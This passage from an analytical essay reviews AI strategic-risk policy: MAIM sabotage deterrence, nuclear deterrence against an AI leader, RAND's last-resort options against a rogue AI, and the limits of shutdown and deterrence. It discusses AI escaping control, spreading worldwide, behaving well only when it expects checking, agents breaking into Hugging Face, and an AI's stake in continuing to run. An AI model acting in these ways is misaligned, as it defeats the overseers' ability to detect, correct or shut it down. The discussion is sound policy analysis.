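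It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because a company can automate its research gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. The paper distinguishes AI that assists human researchers from AI that does all the research, but a company could go from 80% automation to 85% and then to 90%, and no single increase may seem worth a war. Schelling illustrated this tactic with a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Hendrycks and colleagues class setting thresholds and watching rivals as "wicked" problems, which have no final solution and need constant adjustment.

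A country could also spread its computers over many sites. If a project used ten equal sites and each attack had a 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 35%. This may not matter much for MAIM, since destroying half the sites would roughly double the time the project still needed. Location may matter more, since Chinese companies, for example, have rented advanced chips in Malaysia, and stopping a Chinese project there by force would mean attacking Malaysia.

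An attack that only delays the target leaves it with its scientists and most of what they have learned. If the target rebuilds, its rival has to attack again to prolong the delay, and each attack adds to the risk of war. If each attack had a 5% chance of starting a war, ten attacks would have about a 40% chance of starting one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would discourage an AI race but objects that it risks military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues would respond by developing more ways to attack AI projects with software. This works only while attackers stay ahead of defenders, and AI is already helping defenders find and fix security flaws.

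RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose almost the opposite policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. Under MAIM, a rival might see that resilience as preparation for a bid to dominate.

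I think MAIM is more convincing as a description of a danger than as a plan for stability. The paper gives good reasons to expect that a government which feared losing everything would consider sabotage, but weaker reasons to expect that both sides would recognise the same limits and stop before reaching them. The paper partly accepts this, since it says the standoff isn't meant to last for decades and expresses hope that states will use it to agree on inspections.

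### Nuclear weapons and an AI leader

A country that falls behind in AI can also protect itself with nuclear weapons. It has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Several countries have one mainly because of their submarines, which are very hard to find at sea. A single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

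As long as Russia or China has a secure second strike, a country with far better AI can't conquer it without risking its own cities. It could still outgrow its rival economically, take over the rival's export markets or dominate its weaker neighbours. Hendrycks and colleagues call a military advantage that falls short of defeating nuclear rivals "subnuclear dominance", and reserve "strategic monopoly" for a country that can defeat even them.

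Some people expect AI to make such a monopoly possible. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. They quote former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the military advantage from AI would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". AI might find submarines by making the ocean "transparent", track missile launchers on land, or disable an enemy's means of giving orders. Robot factories might also build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

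Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani disputed this in an August 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI, because finding hidden weapons, cutting a rival's lines of command and shooting down its missiles would remain extremely difficult.

The attacker has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, and the attacker's missile defences stop 90% of the rest. On average, one warhead gets through. Even if the attack destroyed 99% and the defences stopped 95% of the rest, the attacker would still have about a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. Because the attacker couldn't rehearse against the real enemy, it would have to trust its AI's prediction that everything would work the first time.

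Material limits apply here too. AI can get more out of a sensor's data, but somebody has to build the sensors and put them in the ocean. Building thousands of interceptors per missile would require a robot economy that takes years to grow, even on optimistic estimates. During those years a rival could build more missiles, add decoys or move its launchers more often, and it would probably notice the factories. Aschenbrenner's view is most plausible if a superintelligence finds some way round nuclear weapons that nobody has thought of, which is hard to rule out or plan for.

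Fear of AI could make an accidental war more likely long before AI could defeat a nuclear power. A government that thought its submarines would soon be detectable might order its forces to launch at the first warning of an attack.

This debate also affects MAIM. A country has much more reason to bomb a rival's data centres if it expects AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless than if those weapons will protect it from conquest whatever the rival builds. But nuclear weapons can't protect it from a rival that loses control of its AI, so it would have some reason for sabotage even if they did prevent conquest.

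### RAND's study of last-resort measures

The machines may also be controlled by an ally, or by no one. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of human extinction, asks what the United States could do about an AI that had escaped human control, spread around the world and become an immediate threat to humanity. He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the American government might carry out quickly by itself.

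| Measure | What it might achieve | Why it might fail | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | damage electronics and power grids over large areas | buildings shield much of the equipment inside them | loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate | there are too many connections, and many are outside American control | severe disruption to finance, public safety, utilities and armed forces |
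| Releasing other AI programs against it | take over its computing resources or delete it | nobody has built such programs, and the rogue AI might beat them | probably the least, unless the new programs also escape control |

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can burn out electronics. The strongest effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Portugal. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength. Power lines are more vulnerable than data centres, so the pulse might hurt people more than the AI. The explosions would also look to other nuclear powers exactly like the start of an American nuclear attack.

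Shutting down the internet would need a great deal of cooperation, because more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned and networks connect at over 1,500 exchange points. American organisations run much of the internet's central address directory, which might make that part easier to shut down, but Vermeer doubts that doing so would stop a very capable AI. Even a successful shutdown of the whole internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the work.

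The AI programs come in two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer" AI would try to find and delete it. A hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could break into. But the limits that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other measures, but calls them highly speculative.

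Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing the situation. This conclusion doesn't cover cutting the power to particular data centres or striking them with missiles, which the study leaves out because neither would easily reach the whole world. He thinks that if people know which machines to target, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

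He also assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain it, which doesn't exist yet. An AI that still needed power-station staff would be much easier to stop, provided people acted before it spread.

### Deciding to switch it off

In his second Hinton lecture, Christiano argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, partly for reasons that concern people's decisions more than the machines. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies' and governments' methods of assessing risk are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong, or to respond properly. If AI improved very quickly, developers could lose control partway through without realising it.

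A monitoring system that raised too many false alarms would make this worse. If a company had a real emergency once in ten years and a false alarm once a month, it would have 120 false alarms for every real emergency. If each alarm meant shutting down a service that hospitals and banks relied on, managers would soon start to investigate before shutting anything down. That would be sensible almost every time, but the delay could be disastrous in a real emergency.

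Officials would also have to work out who was responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that this emerged as a key need in an exercise where participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. If the attack might have come from China, the president would be thinking about retaliation, but if it came from an American company's AI, he would need to shut down computers at home and might want China's help.

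Christiano also thinks AI companies' security is so weak that if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance someone would steal the system or the methods for making it. Switching off the company's computers wouldn't affect a stolen copy. A government that expected this might let the company carry on, reasoning that a dangerous system in its own country was better than one in a rival's.

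Most of these problems involve delay and disagreement, which people can prepare for. A company could decide beforehand who has the authority to cut the power, practise doing it, and make sure essential services can run without the AI for a few days. After the Gulf strikes, customers with backups elsewhere recovered far better than those whose only data was in Bahrain. Officials would also be less afraid of switching off the AI if hospitals could work without it.

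Preparing for a shutdown helps less if the AI is good at hiding what it is doing. A practised shutdown team is of little use when nobody sees a reason to give the order, and Christiano thinks systems can learn to behave well when they expect someone to be checking. The off-switch is therefore a much better defence against an AI that openly resists than against one that seems to be working normally.

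### Deterring an AI

If people can't be sure of catching an AI in time, they might try to deter it by threatening to shut it down. The political scientist who writes the newsletter hegemon doubts that such deterrence would work as it does between states. Nuclear deterrence works because each country has cities and people that its enemy could destroy, but a misaligned AI has no population, territory or industry to lose.

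The threat of shutdown works only if the AI expects people to carry it out and cares about continuing to run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't seem to have expected any punishment. A system that exists in many copies may not mind losing one, and an agent built for a single short task may not care what happens to it afterwards.

This argument is good for today's agents but weaker for the systems in takeover scenarios. An AI that wanted to reshape the world over many years would usually need to keep running, so it would have something to lose. It might also have factories or data centres that people could destroy. A threat to switch off every copy could then matter to it a great deal, but people would have to be able to carry it out, and Vermeer doubts they could once an AI has spread around the world.

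A government would also have to be willing to attack or shut down the data centres. If the country's hospitals, banks and army all ran on the same AI, doing so would hurt the government too, and the AI might not believe the threat. The government could make the threat more credible by keeping some of those services independent of the AI. It would also have to offer the AI something better than shutdown in return for cooperating.

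hegemon thinks relations between governments and their own armies offer a better comparison than nuclear deterrence. A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but such an army could also overthrow it. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, split up the command, and stop units from sharing information. This makes the army worse at fighting, much as restricting what an AI can reach makes it less useful. Governments also never finish the job, because they have to keep controlling the army for as long as they have one. A ruler facing a dangerous foreign enemy may have to give his generals more freedom than he would like, and a government racing a rival to build better AI could come under the same pressure to loosen its restrictions.
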